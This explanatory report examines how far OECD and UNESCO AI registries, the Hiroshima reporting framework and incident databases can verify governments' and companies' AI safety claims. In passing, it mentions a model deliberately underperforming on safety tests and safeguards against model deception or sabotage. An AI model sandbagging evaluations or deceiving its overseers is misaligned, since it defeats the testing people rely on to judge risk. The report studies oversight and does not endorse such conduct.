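# What international AI registries and observatories can and cannot verify

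## What these bodies do and what it means to verify a claim

An AI observatory gathers and publishes information on AI policy or on events involving AI, usually without the power to demand or inspect anything. An AI registry lists governments, companies or AI systems, with the same details for each. Entry is either voluntary or required by law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries, runs three kinds of collection, covering government policies, companies' answers about their own practices, and AI-related harm.

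The policy collection is a database on the OECD AI Policy Observatory website, where officials in each country enter their own strategies, laws and programmes. The OECD (2024) reported that it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima framework for the G7 group of large economies. This is a questionnaire in which companies and other organisations volunteer written answers about how they manage AI risks. In late November 2026, the OECD's list of respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers harm, with a database of incidents drawn from news reports.

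The OECD states on its Hiroshima page that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a similar notice about the news reports.

### What the OECD can require

The Observatory grew out of the OECD AI Principles, which member governments adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for anyone who builds or uses AI, including accountability and robustness and safety, and five recommendations for national policy. In the same text, the governments told an OECD committee to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy. The OECD launched the Observatory for that purpose on 27 February 2020, with a policy database it had built with the European Commission. The launch leaflet, the OECD's *A platform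 to share and shape AI policies*, describes the aim as helping countries "enable, nurture and monitor" responsible AI development. On that wording, the countries do the monitoring and the OECD gives them a place to exchange information.

According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the AI Principles by the time governments updated them in 2024. Under the OECD's founding treaty, *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), members agree to "furnish the Organisation with the information necessary" for its tasks, and the Organisation may take binding decisions or make recommendations. Any member can block a binding decision, and members that abstain are not bound by it. The AI Principles are a recommendation, which the OECD describes as "not legally binding" but a political commitment that governments should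 do their best to honour.

No article of the Convention lets OECD staff inspect a ministry, demand a particular file or fine a government for a wrong answer. The OECD has even less power over companies, which are not parties to the Convention and so have no duty under it to provide information. Those that answer the Hiroshima questionnaire do so voluntarily. The OECD can publish what it receives, and its committee must report to the governing Council on how countries apply the Principles within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that.

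### Self-reports, assessments and audits

A self-report is information that comes from the party it describes, such as a government's account of its own AI strategy or a company's account of its own safety tests. It may well be accurate, since companies know more about their models than anyone else, but readers may not be able to tell from the report alone whether it is.

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim does not control. A second document from the same company does not verify the first, however detailed it is. Internal company records can count if an outsider chooses which ones to see and can tell whether anyone has altered them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation, where evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company. A laboratory that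 measures how well a model writes malicious code has evaluated the model. It verifies a claim only if it compares the result with that claim, such as a company's statement that the model cannot write such code.

A third-party assessment is any test or review of a company or its models by an outside organisation, whatever its access. An audit is a third-party assessment that checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The definition requires non-public information because independent assessors seldom have access to it. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have this access but also a commercial interest in the answer, while most outside assessors have no such interest but work from public documents and products. Companies cannot solve this just by publishing more, because they have good reason to withhold some details, such as how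 a person might use a model to make a biological weapon, and they may use some of their riskiest systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them. Brundage and several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote auditing, so they have a stake in the remedy, although their description of the problem does not depend on it.

Incident databases need definitions of another sort. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the ones the OECD uses. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which actual harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use an AI system or from a malfunction in it. The harm may be:

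- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, so near misses are hazards. The definitions are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and training a model on someone else's protected material can be an incident before anybody has used the model. Somebody has to establish that harm occurred and that an AI system led to it before classifying an event as an incident, or judge what might have followed before classifying it as a hazard, and a newspaper may report the event without having done either.

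### Four questions about one claim

Verifying a safety claim involves four questions: was the claim made, does the measure it describes exist, is the measure followed, and does it work? Suppose a company enters this sentence in a registry: "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release." Dangerous capabilities are skills such as carrying out a cyberattack or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

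| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim made? | A dated copy of the sentence under the company's name | Anyone who can read the registry or an archive of it |
| Does the measure exist? | The tests, the people and computers that run them, and results for at least one model | The company, and any outside testers it works with |
| Is the measure followed? | A complete list of models and versions, with the dates of each test and each release | The company |
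| Does it work? | Trials in which the tests catch a dangerous capability that is known to be there | The company and outside researchers in part; for some capabilities, perhaps nobody |

A registry can verify claims in the top row almost on its own. The OECD publishes each organisation's Hiroshima answers in full, under that organisation's name. By submitting them, the organisation confirms that it has obtained the necessary internal authorisations, which makes it awkward to say later that an answer was unauthorised.

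Published documents provide some evidence that the tests exist. AI companies often release a "system card" with a new model, a report on its abilities and the safety tests the company ran. Detailed results make it unlikely that the company ran no tests at all. But the company chose what to publish, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

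Whether the company keeps its rule depends on what "every", "new" and "before" mean. A dispute over Google's Gemini models was about whether one of them was "new". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that on 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released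 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an undisclosed new model. Google may have tested everything on time, but outsiders cannot tell, because only Google knows which model Deep Think was running on 12 February and when its staff had tested that model.

The words "before release" also leave a gap, because a company could keep the promise while its staff used an untested model internally for months.

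Whether the tests work is the hardest thing to establish, and the company itself may not know. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to assess whether a model can operate independently over long periods, and relies on tests that it believes can substitute for one. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems improve. Incident databases can help somewhat afterwards, since a serious incident involving a capability that the tests had ruled out would be evidence against the tests. An absence of recorded incidents proves much less, because the tests may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have reported the harm.

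A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. A company can run a useless test on every model it makes, or skip an excellent one when a launch is running late. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

### What publication is worth without checking

Even a registry that checks nothing records who said what, and when. Other people can then compare a company's statement with what the company does, or with what it said the year before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have Hiroshima reports from both 2025 and 2026, so a reader can check whether any promises in the earlier reports are missing from the later ones.

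Statements that companies published elsewhere show how much outsiders can check without inside access. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach using the company's own documents, which was possible because the policy set a numerical limit.

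OpenAI's case was less clear. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's published framework as requiring extra safeguards against deception or sabotage by any model with that rating, and alleged that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied, Nolan reports, that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it said this one could not. Because the framework was public, outsiders could find the apparent breach and press OpenAI to explain how it interpreted its own rule. But they still had to rely on OpenAI's stand-in tests and the judgement of its internal experts as to whether the model lacked that ability.

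Published statements can also become the subject of a lawsuit. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices, among other things. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and contrasts it with harms that ChatGPT allegedly caused. It makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and all others "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but has no direct knowledge of them. Similarly, an outside reader of a registry has direct knowledge of what a company has published, but generally not of the facts behind it.

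Companies that expect their words to be quoted back at them have a reason to be vague. Gallagher argues that Anthropic responded to California's new safety law this way, keeping its detailed safety policy voluntary and writing a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. Gallagher is a critic, and a company might have other reasons for separating the two, but the incentive is real. Critics could easily hold xAI's threshold against the company because it was precise, whereas a policy of "taking honesty seriously" would have given them nothing to measure.

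A more basic objection to publishing unchecked claims is that an official-looking list makes them seem more credible. The OECD is clearly aware of this risk. It offers Hiroshima participants recognition under a brand, and warns on the same page that the brand does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that the organisation follows the G7's code of conduct. A customer who sees the brand on a company's website may never see the warning.

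The best evidence for the worry comes from the United Nations Global Compact, whose member companies pledge to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members report on their own progress. The Compact does not verify these reports, and expels only members that fail to report for years. In *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2014) followed about 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that cost money to change, and improved only on superficial ones. Firms choose whether to join, which could distort the comparison, so Berliner and Prakash used several statistical methods to correct for that. They also cite research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members began to pollute less than non-members once it introduced outside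 monitoring.

That study measured what firms did, not whether anyone believed the UN had vetted them. Some evidence on belief comes from medicine. In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies*, Turner found that American businesses used the US government's registry of medical studies to recruit paying clients for stem cell treatments that the regulator had not approved. According to CIRM, California's stem cell agency, Turner counted seven studies that disclosed the charge and 11 more that charged patients without disclosing it, and said the listings "lend an air of legitimacy and credibility" to the clinics. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* describes three women who went legally blind after a $5,000 procedure in what they believed was a registered clinical trial. The officials, journalists and corporate buyers who consult an AI registry may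 be warier than patients looking for treatment, though none of these studies tested that.

Even the body that keeps the list can overstate what it shows. In its 2024 report to its Council, the OECD counted 850 policy initiatives that governments signed up to the AI Principles had themselves reported, and concluded that this "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrated the governments' commitment to putting the Principles into practice.

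## What governments report about their own policies

The 850 initiatives in that count came from an online survey of officials the OECD calls national contact points. A government can appoint one or more, and the OECD sends them a link to the survey.

### How an entry gets into the database

In guidance that it last updated on 15 February 2023, the OECD put three questions to contact points:

- What bodies and arrangements coordinate AI policy across government and monitor it?
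- What policies carry out the five recommendations to governments in the AI Principles, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change?
- What initiatives address the ethical problems that AI raises, such as fairness, transparency and safety?

The contact point labelled each initiative with at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as "National strategies, agendas and plans". These labels help people search the database, and the OECD advised contact points to pick the closest one if none fit exactly. Other fields covered the AI Principles that the initiative addressed, any private funding, the budget, and whether anyone had evaluated it. Contact points who could not answer a mandatory question could leave it blank and tell the OECD.

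The rules on what to include were loose. Governments could enter a strategy they were only planning to launch, so an entry did not always mean the policy existed. A data protection law qualified if it mentioned AI. The OECD encouraged contact points to correct their own country's old entries, but the guidance described no check by OECD staff and no way for an outsider to dispute an entry.

In 2025, the OECD replaced its database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), with a new site, the Policy Navigator. The old database held just over 1,000 initiatives in March of that year. The Navigator opened with more than 1,300, according to the OECD, and by 2026 it had 2,297 from more than 80 jurisdictions.

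According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, a government's submission now appears on the site immediately, and OECD analysts and contact points review it afterwards. Readers may therefore see an entry that only its author has looked at. Contact points also validate their country's data twice a year.

OECD analysts also add entries themselves. Before launching a new tool in June 2026, they searched for missing initiatives and uploaded them so that each policy topic would have examples from several regions. The Navigator is therefore no longer purely a collection of self-reports, and part of its growth comes from the OECD's own searches.

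### What the OECD's review catches

The OECD describes its review inconsistently. The *Pilot* document states that the OECD secretariat "does not vet submissions for effectiveness". The FAQ page of the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* describes the Navigator's contents as "vetted by OECD analysts and our government contact points", but the toolkit's terms of use warn that the OECD "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of the information there. All three statements could be true if vetting means sorting entries and checking that they concern AI, but most readers would expect the word to mean more.

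Factual errors can get through, even about very well-known policies. On 3 June 2026 a contact point added the OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry on President Trump's main order on AI, and an OECD analyst updated it the next day. According to the entry, Trump signed the order on 20 January 2025 and used it to revoke President Biden's earlier AI order, number 14110. The official text, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated 23 January. Biden's order had already been rescinded on 20 January, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from NIST, the US standards agency. The wrong signing date was still in the Navigator on 22 November 2026, on the page for Biden's order, the OECD's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

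Anyone with the official text, including the analyst, could have corrected these small mistakes in a minute, so the note "Updated by: OECD analyst" does not mean that somebody has compared an entry with the policy. Other entries suggest the same. The Navigator's entry about itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), and its entry about France's AI strategy both list 9 July 2025 as the date added and 25 December 2025 as the date of an analyst's update, which suggests that the OECD processed entries in bulk. The "Initiative overview" in the Navigator's entry about itself reads "To be determined".

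The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, released on 2 June 2026, gives officials Navigator entries from other countries as examples. It also includes a questionnaire in which officials assess their own country's policies by choosing "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". An official who knows that the country has no oversight body would choose "No/Don't know", and so would one who doesn't know whether it has one. The OECD does not score the answers, rank countries or publish the results. Governments wanted it that way. Participants in a Latin American workshop, for example, asked for a tool that would guide them rather than evaluate them. Keeping the answers private may make officials more candid, but it gives outsiders no new evidence.

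The OECD chooses the examples by having three language models judge whether each document addresses the policy topic and sending uncertain cases to its analysts. This process checks documents for relevance but not accuracy. The entry on Trump's order is obviously relevant to AI governance, so its wrong date would not exclude it. The *Pilot* document nevertheless says the examples come from "verified OECD sources". This applies the word "verified" to governments' unchecked descriptions of their own policies, although the OECD disclaims verification in the terms of use.

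### Aaronson's check of the 2022 database

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University, compared the database's entries with national sources between April and August 2022. *Building Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2023) reports that the database listed 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union on 25 August. Thirty were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Governments said that 48 of these had been evaluated, and Aaronson looked for each evaluation.

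| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report or other document that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| A completed evaluation with a clear method | 4 |
| An evaluation with no stated method, which she classed as in progress | 3 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

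Some of the failures look like carelessness that clicking on the links would have revealed. The link for a Swedish initiative led to a non-existent page on the OECD's site, apparently because someone had typed the address of Sweden's parliament without its prefix. Poland linked to the text of its AI policy as if that were an evaluation of it, and India did much the same with guidelines on gene therapy.

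The four completed evaluations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only one is about an AI programme, Canada's national AI strategy. The consulting firm Accenture produced that evaluation in 2020 with CIFAR, the research institute the government had chosen to lead the strategy. The others concern a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and, in a 2011 study, Norway's data protection regulator. Aaronson judged all four useful and generally credible, but had doubts about how independent three of them were. The Danish one had an international panel, but even that panel relied partly on the fund's self-assessment and did not receive all the data it requested.

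Aaronson's evidence supports the claim that a reader of the database could confirm very few of the evaluations that governments reported. It does not establish her broader conclusion that governments "have yet to effectively evaluate their efforts", because an evaluation may exist even if the database does not link to it. Aaronson had to request a copy of Norway's evaluation by email, for example. Some of the 27 initiatives without links may also have been evaluated, as may some of the 732 that governments did not mark as evaluated.

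The classification also involved judgement. An earlier version, *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2022), counted nine reports and one evaluation in progress, while the final paper counts eight reports and three evaluations in progress. Both versions counted four completed evaluations with a clear method.

OECD staff, commenting on a draft, said that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. They added that the OECD encouraged countries to carry out evaluations. Aaronson objected that some programmes were decades old, including an Italian one from 1969. That only partly answers the OECD's point, since the Italian entry was for a supercomputing consortium that long predates modern AI policy. The OECD's point was reasonable in 2022, but it is much weaker now that policies from 2019 are seven years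 old.

Aaronson also found mismatches between the database and governments' own websites. Australia had two entries for AI doctoral scholarships, but its national site listed one programme. In other cases she found no sign that a government had done what it reported, such as holding a public consultation. She does not give a total for these mismatches, so her study does not establish how often entries are wrong. As a possible explanation, OECD staff said that contact points may not have complete or current information from all the agencies that work on AI. If so, even honest and careful contact points will submit some errors.

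The database has almost tripled in size since Aaronson's count, and the OECD has introduced a review process, so her percentages may no longer hold. But the database still includes the fields she examined, and the OECD still relies on governments to fill them in.

### UNESCO's alternative

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gives more of the work to outsiders. Its 2023 Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire about how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It covers law, society, the economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. A consultant or research organisation usually leads the assessment with a national team, using statistics, official documents and consultations. UNESCO publishes country reports on its observatory website.

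A readiness assessment has a clear advantage over the OECD's survey because someone other than the responsible ministry can look for gaps and write about them. It still falls short of an audit, because the assessor depends on the government's cooperation and on documents that ministries supply. The advantage shrinks if officials can remove unwelcome findings before publication. The assessment also mainly covers whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills it needs, so a country could do well on it and still enforce its laws badly.

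### What an entry can confirm

Readers can use the Navigator mainly to answer the first of the four questions about a claim. An entry usually shows that a government has said it has a policy, along with the date and who added the entry. Entries that OECD analysts write are an exception, because the government may never have made the claim in that form.

The Navigator can often also help show that the policy exists. The published text of a law is good evidence that the law exists, and readers can check an entry against it, as with Trump's order. But in 2026 the Navigator held 1,091 documents for its 2,297 initiatives, so many entries offer at most a link to a text elsewhere. For a task force or training programme, even an official document may only describe what the government intended to set up.

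Spending is harder to confirm. The French entry, the OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025), lists an estimated budget of €500 million a year. Its text mentions about €1 billion for the strategy's main aims over 2022–25, or between €250 million and €330 million a year. The difference may be money for particular sectors, which the text mentions without an amount, or the budget field may record one end of a range. These figures are estimates and commitments, and only France's public accounts could show what the government spent. The entry also records that the strategy has been evaluated, but it lists the evaluator as "Other" and the results as not public, so readers cannot use it to check the findings.

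An entry also cannot show that anyone follows a policy. The labels on the entry for Trump's order, "Active" and "Binding", describe its legal status. A reader would have to look at what federal agencies did to learn whether they repealed any rules because of the order.

The Navigator includes claims about effects, but they come from the people promoting each initiative. In late November 2026 the OECD listed Consult, a British tool that analyses responses to public consultations, with the claim that initial testing suggested it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. That may be right, but to check it an outsider would need the costs of both Consult and the existing methods, and some measure of whether Consult's analysis was as good as theirs.

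The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a government does. The same page listed a Turkish system for marking exams and an ordinance from the Argentine municipality of Escobar alongside Canada's national strategy. The OECD's *AI initiatives from United States* includes Stargate, a data centre project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle established, and its summary mentions no government role. The number also depends on reporting habits. In Aaronson's count Turkey had 32 entries and Japan 23, and OECD staff told her that some contact points report everything their country does while others report less.

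For the same reason, the lack of an entry doesn't show that a country has no policy. Aaronson found that only Argentina and Egypt had listed their participation in UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement, although many other countries had taken part. The OECD acknowledges that it may lack examples on some topics, particularly from lower-income and non-member countries. For those countries, a search may find nothing only because nobody has submitted the policy yet.

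## What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

Companies, like governments, describe themselves to the OECD. An OECD analyst may eventually review a government's policy entry, but the OECD publishes a company's answers under the Hiroshima framework online as written.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, their digital and technology ministers adopted a policy package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

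In March 2024, the G7 issued a declaration at Trento, Italy, committing itself to monitoring whether companies were applying the code. It asked the OECD to work out how. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September that year. They included AI developers, research institutes, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

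The OECD launched the finished version of the framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to reporting under it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 had reported by the end of October.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, contained 39 questions in seven sections.

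| Section | Questions | Example of what it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Whether and how the organisation uses independent outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects privacy |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes clear reports on what its systems can and cannot do |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff in managing risk |
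| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What it does to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Which projects support the UN's development goals |

Some of these questions had several parts. One on information security had five, from storing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to detecting insider threats. Companies could answer at any length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours.

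The form did not request test results. Its closest questions were whether a company used any measures of risk and whether its public documents included test results.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) released the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more organisations, especially smaller ones, to take part. The new form has 31 numbered questions, but all except two have lettered follow-ups, so it is not obviously shorter than the previous one. Many questions now begin with tick boxes. Organisations state whether they develop models, develop applications that use models, or deploy applications, and the form indicates which questions suit each role. New questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with some autonomy.

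Tick boxes make the answers easier to compare. Anyone can now count how many companies say they use "independent third-party red teaming", in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a tick doesn't show which models the outsiders attacked, how much time they had or what they found.

A few boxes do not describe safeguards. In a list of safeguards for the lawful use of training data, a company can tick that its training "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". This is a legal argument of a kind that AI companies have used in copyright disputes, and a court would have to decide whether it was right. A company can also tick that it refrains from unlawfully circumventing technical protections, which the law already requires.

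Some of the open questions in version 2.0 are more demanding than before. They ask who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs, who else must sign off, and how the organisation decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable. A company that answered precisely would give outsiders a standard to hold it to, as xAI did with its numerical limit on lying.

Most questions also have a field where the organisation names the tools and metrics it currently uses, without having to report the scores. A company could therefore list five respected safety benchmarks without revealing that its latest model did badly on all of them.

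Companies that answer the questionnaire also help to write it. Microsoft says it contributed to an informal OECD-led task force behind version 2.0, according to IT Brief UK. Companies' advice is useful because they know which questions they can answer, but they have little reason to suggest questions that would embarrass them.

### What the OECD checks and what the brand means

The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three things that its staff verify: that the reporting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that any links work. The staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The reporting organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

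An organisation that commits to the code of conduct and completes the questionnaire is listed under the HAIP Brand, with its name and logo on the OECD's website. The brand therefore shows only that the organisation has made the commitment and completed the questionnaire.

The OECD may ask an organisation for supporting information that is not public, and may remove it from the brand page if it has given inaccurate information or acted in a way that does not match its report. Removal would embarrass a company that advertises its brand listing. But someone would have to discover the problem first, and because OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, that would probably be a journalist, a watchdog group or a former employee. The FAQ page describes no procedure for them to complain.

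The OECD may also remove organisations that have not reported for more than a year. At the end of November 2026, the latest reports from nine organisations on its list, including Amazon and SoftBank, were more than a year old. The list is also an archive, so these organisations may have lost the brand even though their old reports are still listed.

### Who reports

On 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 from 2026 and 25 from 2025. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. Those 16 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce and Fayston, a Korean preparatory school. Newcomers in 2026 included Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

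France had no reports on the list for 2025 and ten for 2026, when it chaired the G7. This suggests that government encouragement can lead organisations to report, although the simpler form may also have helped.

Some of the largest developers are missing. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have no report from either year, although the OECD named Mistral in May 2026 among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new version. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent, and appear to be ineligible, because an organisation must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI Principles.

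Outsiders can check the pledges against the list. About 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that pledged in May had a 2026 report on the list six months later. Some of the others may have reported under a different name, and the rest may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic reported but does not appear among the pledges.

Bogen and colleagues found a similar gap among the seventeen organisations in the task force that advised on the design of the first version. Fewer than half of them had submitted a report by late November 2025.

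Because Meta and xAI are absent from the framework, nobody can use it to compare their practices with OpenAI's, though their absence is not evidence about how safe those practices are. Answers from companies that do report may be out of date by the time they are published. The OECD published 31 of the 35 reports from 2026 on 2 October. Sixteen of those, including Anthropic's, cover April to June, so a company could have released a new model between the end of that period and publication.

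### What researchers found in the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), written for the OECD, analyses 20 of the 2025 reports across the questionnaire's seven themes. A summary on the OECD's blog, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives ten findings. For example, larger technology companies tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of testing for them. Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical labels.

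This is a useful survey of what companies say they do, but the OECD (2025) said it showed that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The study could not establish that because it relied on the companies' own unchecked reports. The OECD had similarly treated the number of policies governments reported as proof of their commitment.

Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 organisations that had taken part in the reporting, mainly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. The organisations had joined for various reasons. Some worried about the balance between letting companies answer in their own way and making the answers uniform. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

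Both studies drew only on organisations that had chosen to report, so neither could explain why others had not. Bogen and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, tried to reach a wider group. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, people from civil society and staff at major AI companies. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses do not represent the wider AI community. Even among these respondents, who were probably more interested in AI governance than most, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

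Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud computing business by the time the study appeared. But the findings are not favorable to large AI companies, so there is little sign that these ties influenced them.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. In Bogen and colleagues' list, Microsoft's was the longest, OpenAI's had 30 pages and Anthropic's had 10. Length was a poor indicator of content. The second-longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

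About a third of the organisations linked heavily to other websites. Some used links to add detail, while others gave a link instead of an answer. Bogen and colleagues found more linking among larger companies, which already publish a lot about themselves. They also found it odd that some developers of the most capable models gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents the developers had written for their own purposes, since these companies face the most scrutiny and have the most resources to answer in detail. Some smaller firms mixed real information with advertising.

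The 24 organisations' reports differed in scope. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten covered both these practices and particular models, and one focused on specific models. Comparing two reports may therefore mean comparing a general policy with the tests of a single product.

Two of the study's findings matter most for verification. First, organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, so readers could not judge how well a safeguard worked. Second, most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in force from those they were planning or trying out. A statement like "we have a process for reviewing high-risk systems" could describe a committee that meets every week or one that has not yet met, so a reader cannot answer the second of the four questions, whether the measure exists.

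The wording of the questionnaire was partly responsible for the lack of detail. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer truthfully without explaining how they did it. On privacy, Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to say they had policies but said little about what the policies involved, such as how a company obscures personal details in its training data or stops a model from revealing personal information that people have typed into it.

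OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) stated that OpenAI filters websites that mainly collect personal information out of its training data, trains its models to refuse requests for private information, and tests whether they do. It did not report how much personal information gets past the filters or how often the models refuse when they should. An outsider could test the refusals by asking a model for private details about real people, but testing the filters would require access to the training data.

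Version 2.0 only partly fixes this. Its privacy checkboxes cover security measures such as encryption, technical methods of protecting data, controls for business customers, and publishing information about data practices. A company could tick all of them without explaining how it removes personal details from training data. An open question on the company's "key privacy measures" follows, and another question mentions filtering out personal information as an example, but how much readers learn will still depend on how much companies choose to write.

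The new form separates plans from practice a little more clearly. Its instructions specify tools that are "currently in use", and companies can select "Not currently implemented" in a question about controls on AI agents. When companies describe how they tell users that they are dealing with AI, they may include measures that are planned or in testing. Most other questions have nothing similar.

### Two companies' answers on outside testing

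The first questionnaire asked how organisations tested their systems before moving them beyond development, and whether they used independent expertise to assess risks. OpenAI answered both questions with the same description of its work with outsiders. The answer was fairly specific, and some of it could be checked.

| What OpenAI reported in April 2025 | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o before its launch | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o gives more detail, but OpenAI wrote that too. Individual testers could confirm their own part |
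| METR and Apollo, two independent organisations that test AI models, ran tests on its o1 model | Both organisations could confirm or deny this |
| OpenAI publishes outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" | A reader can see what OpenAI published, but not what it left out |
| Outside results help to inform OpenAI's reviews of its models | Only OpenAI's records of its decisions would show whether a result had ever changed one |
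| Assessments of this kind "may also be carried out periodically" | Nothing, because the sentence would be true even if OpenAI never carried them out |

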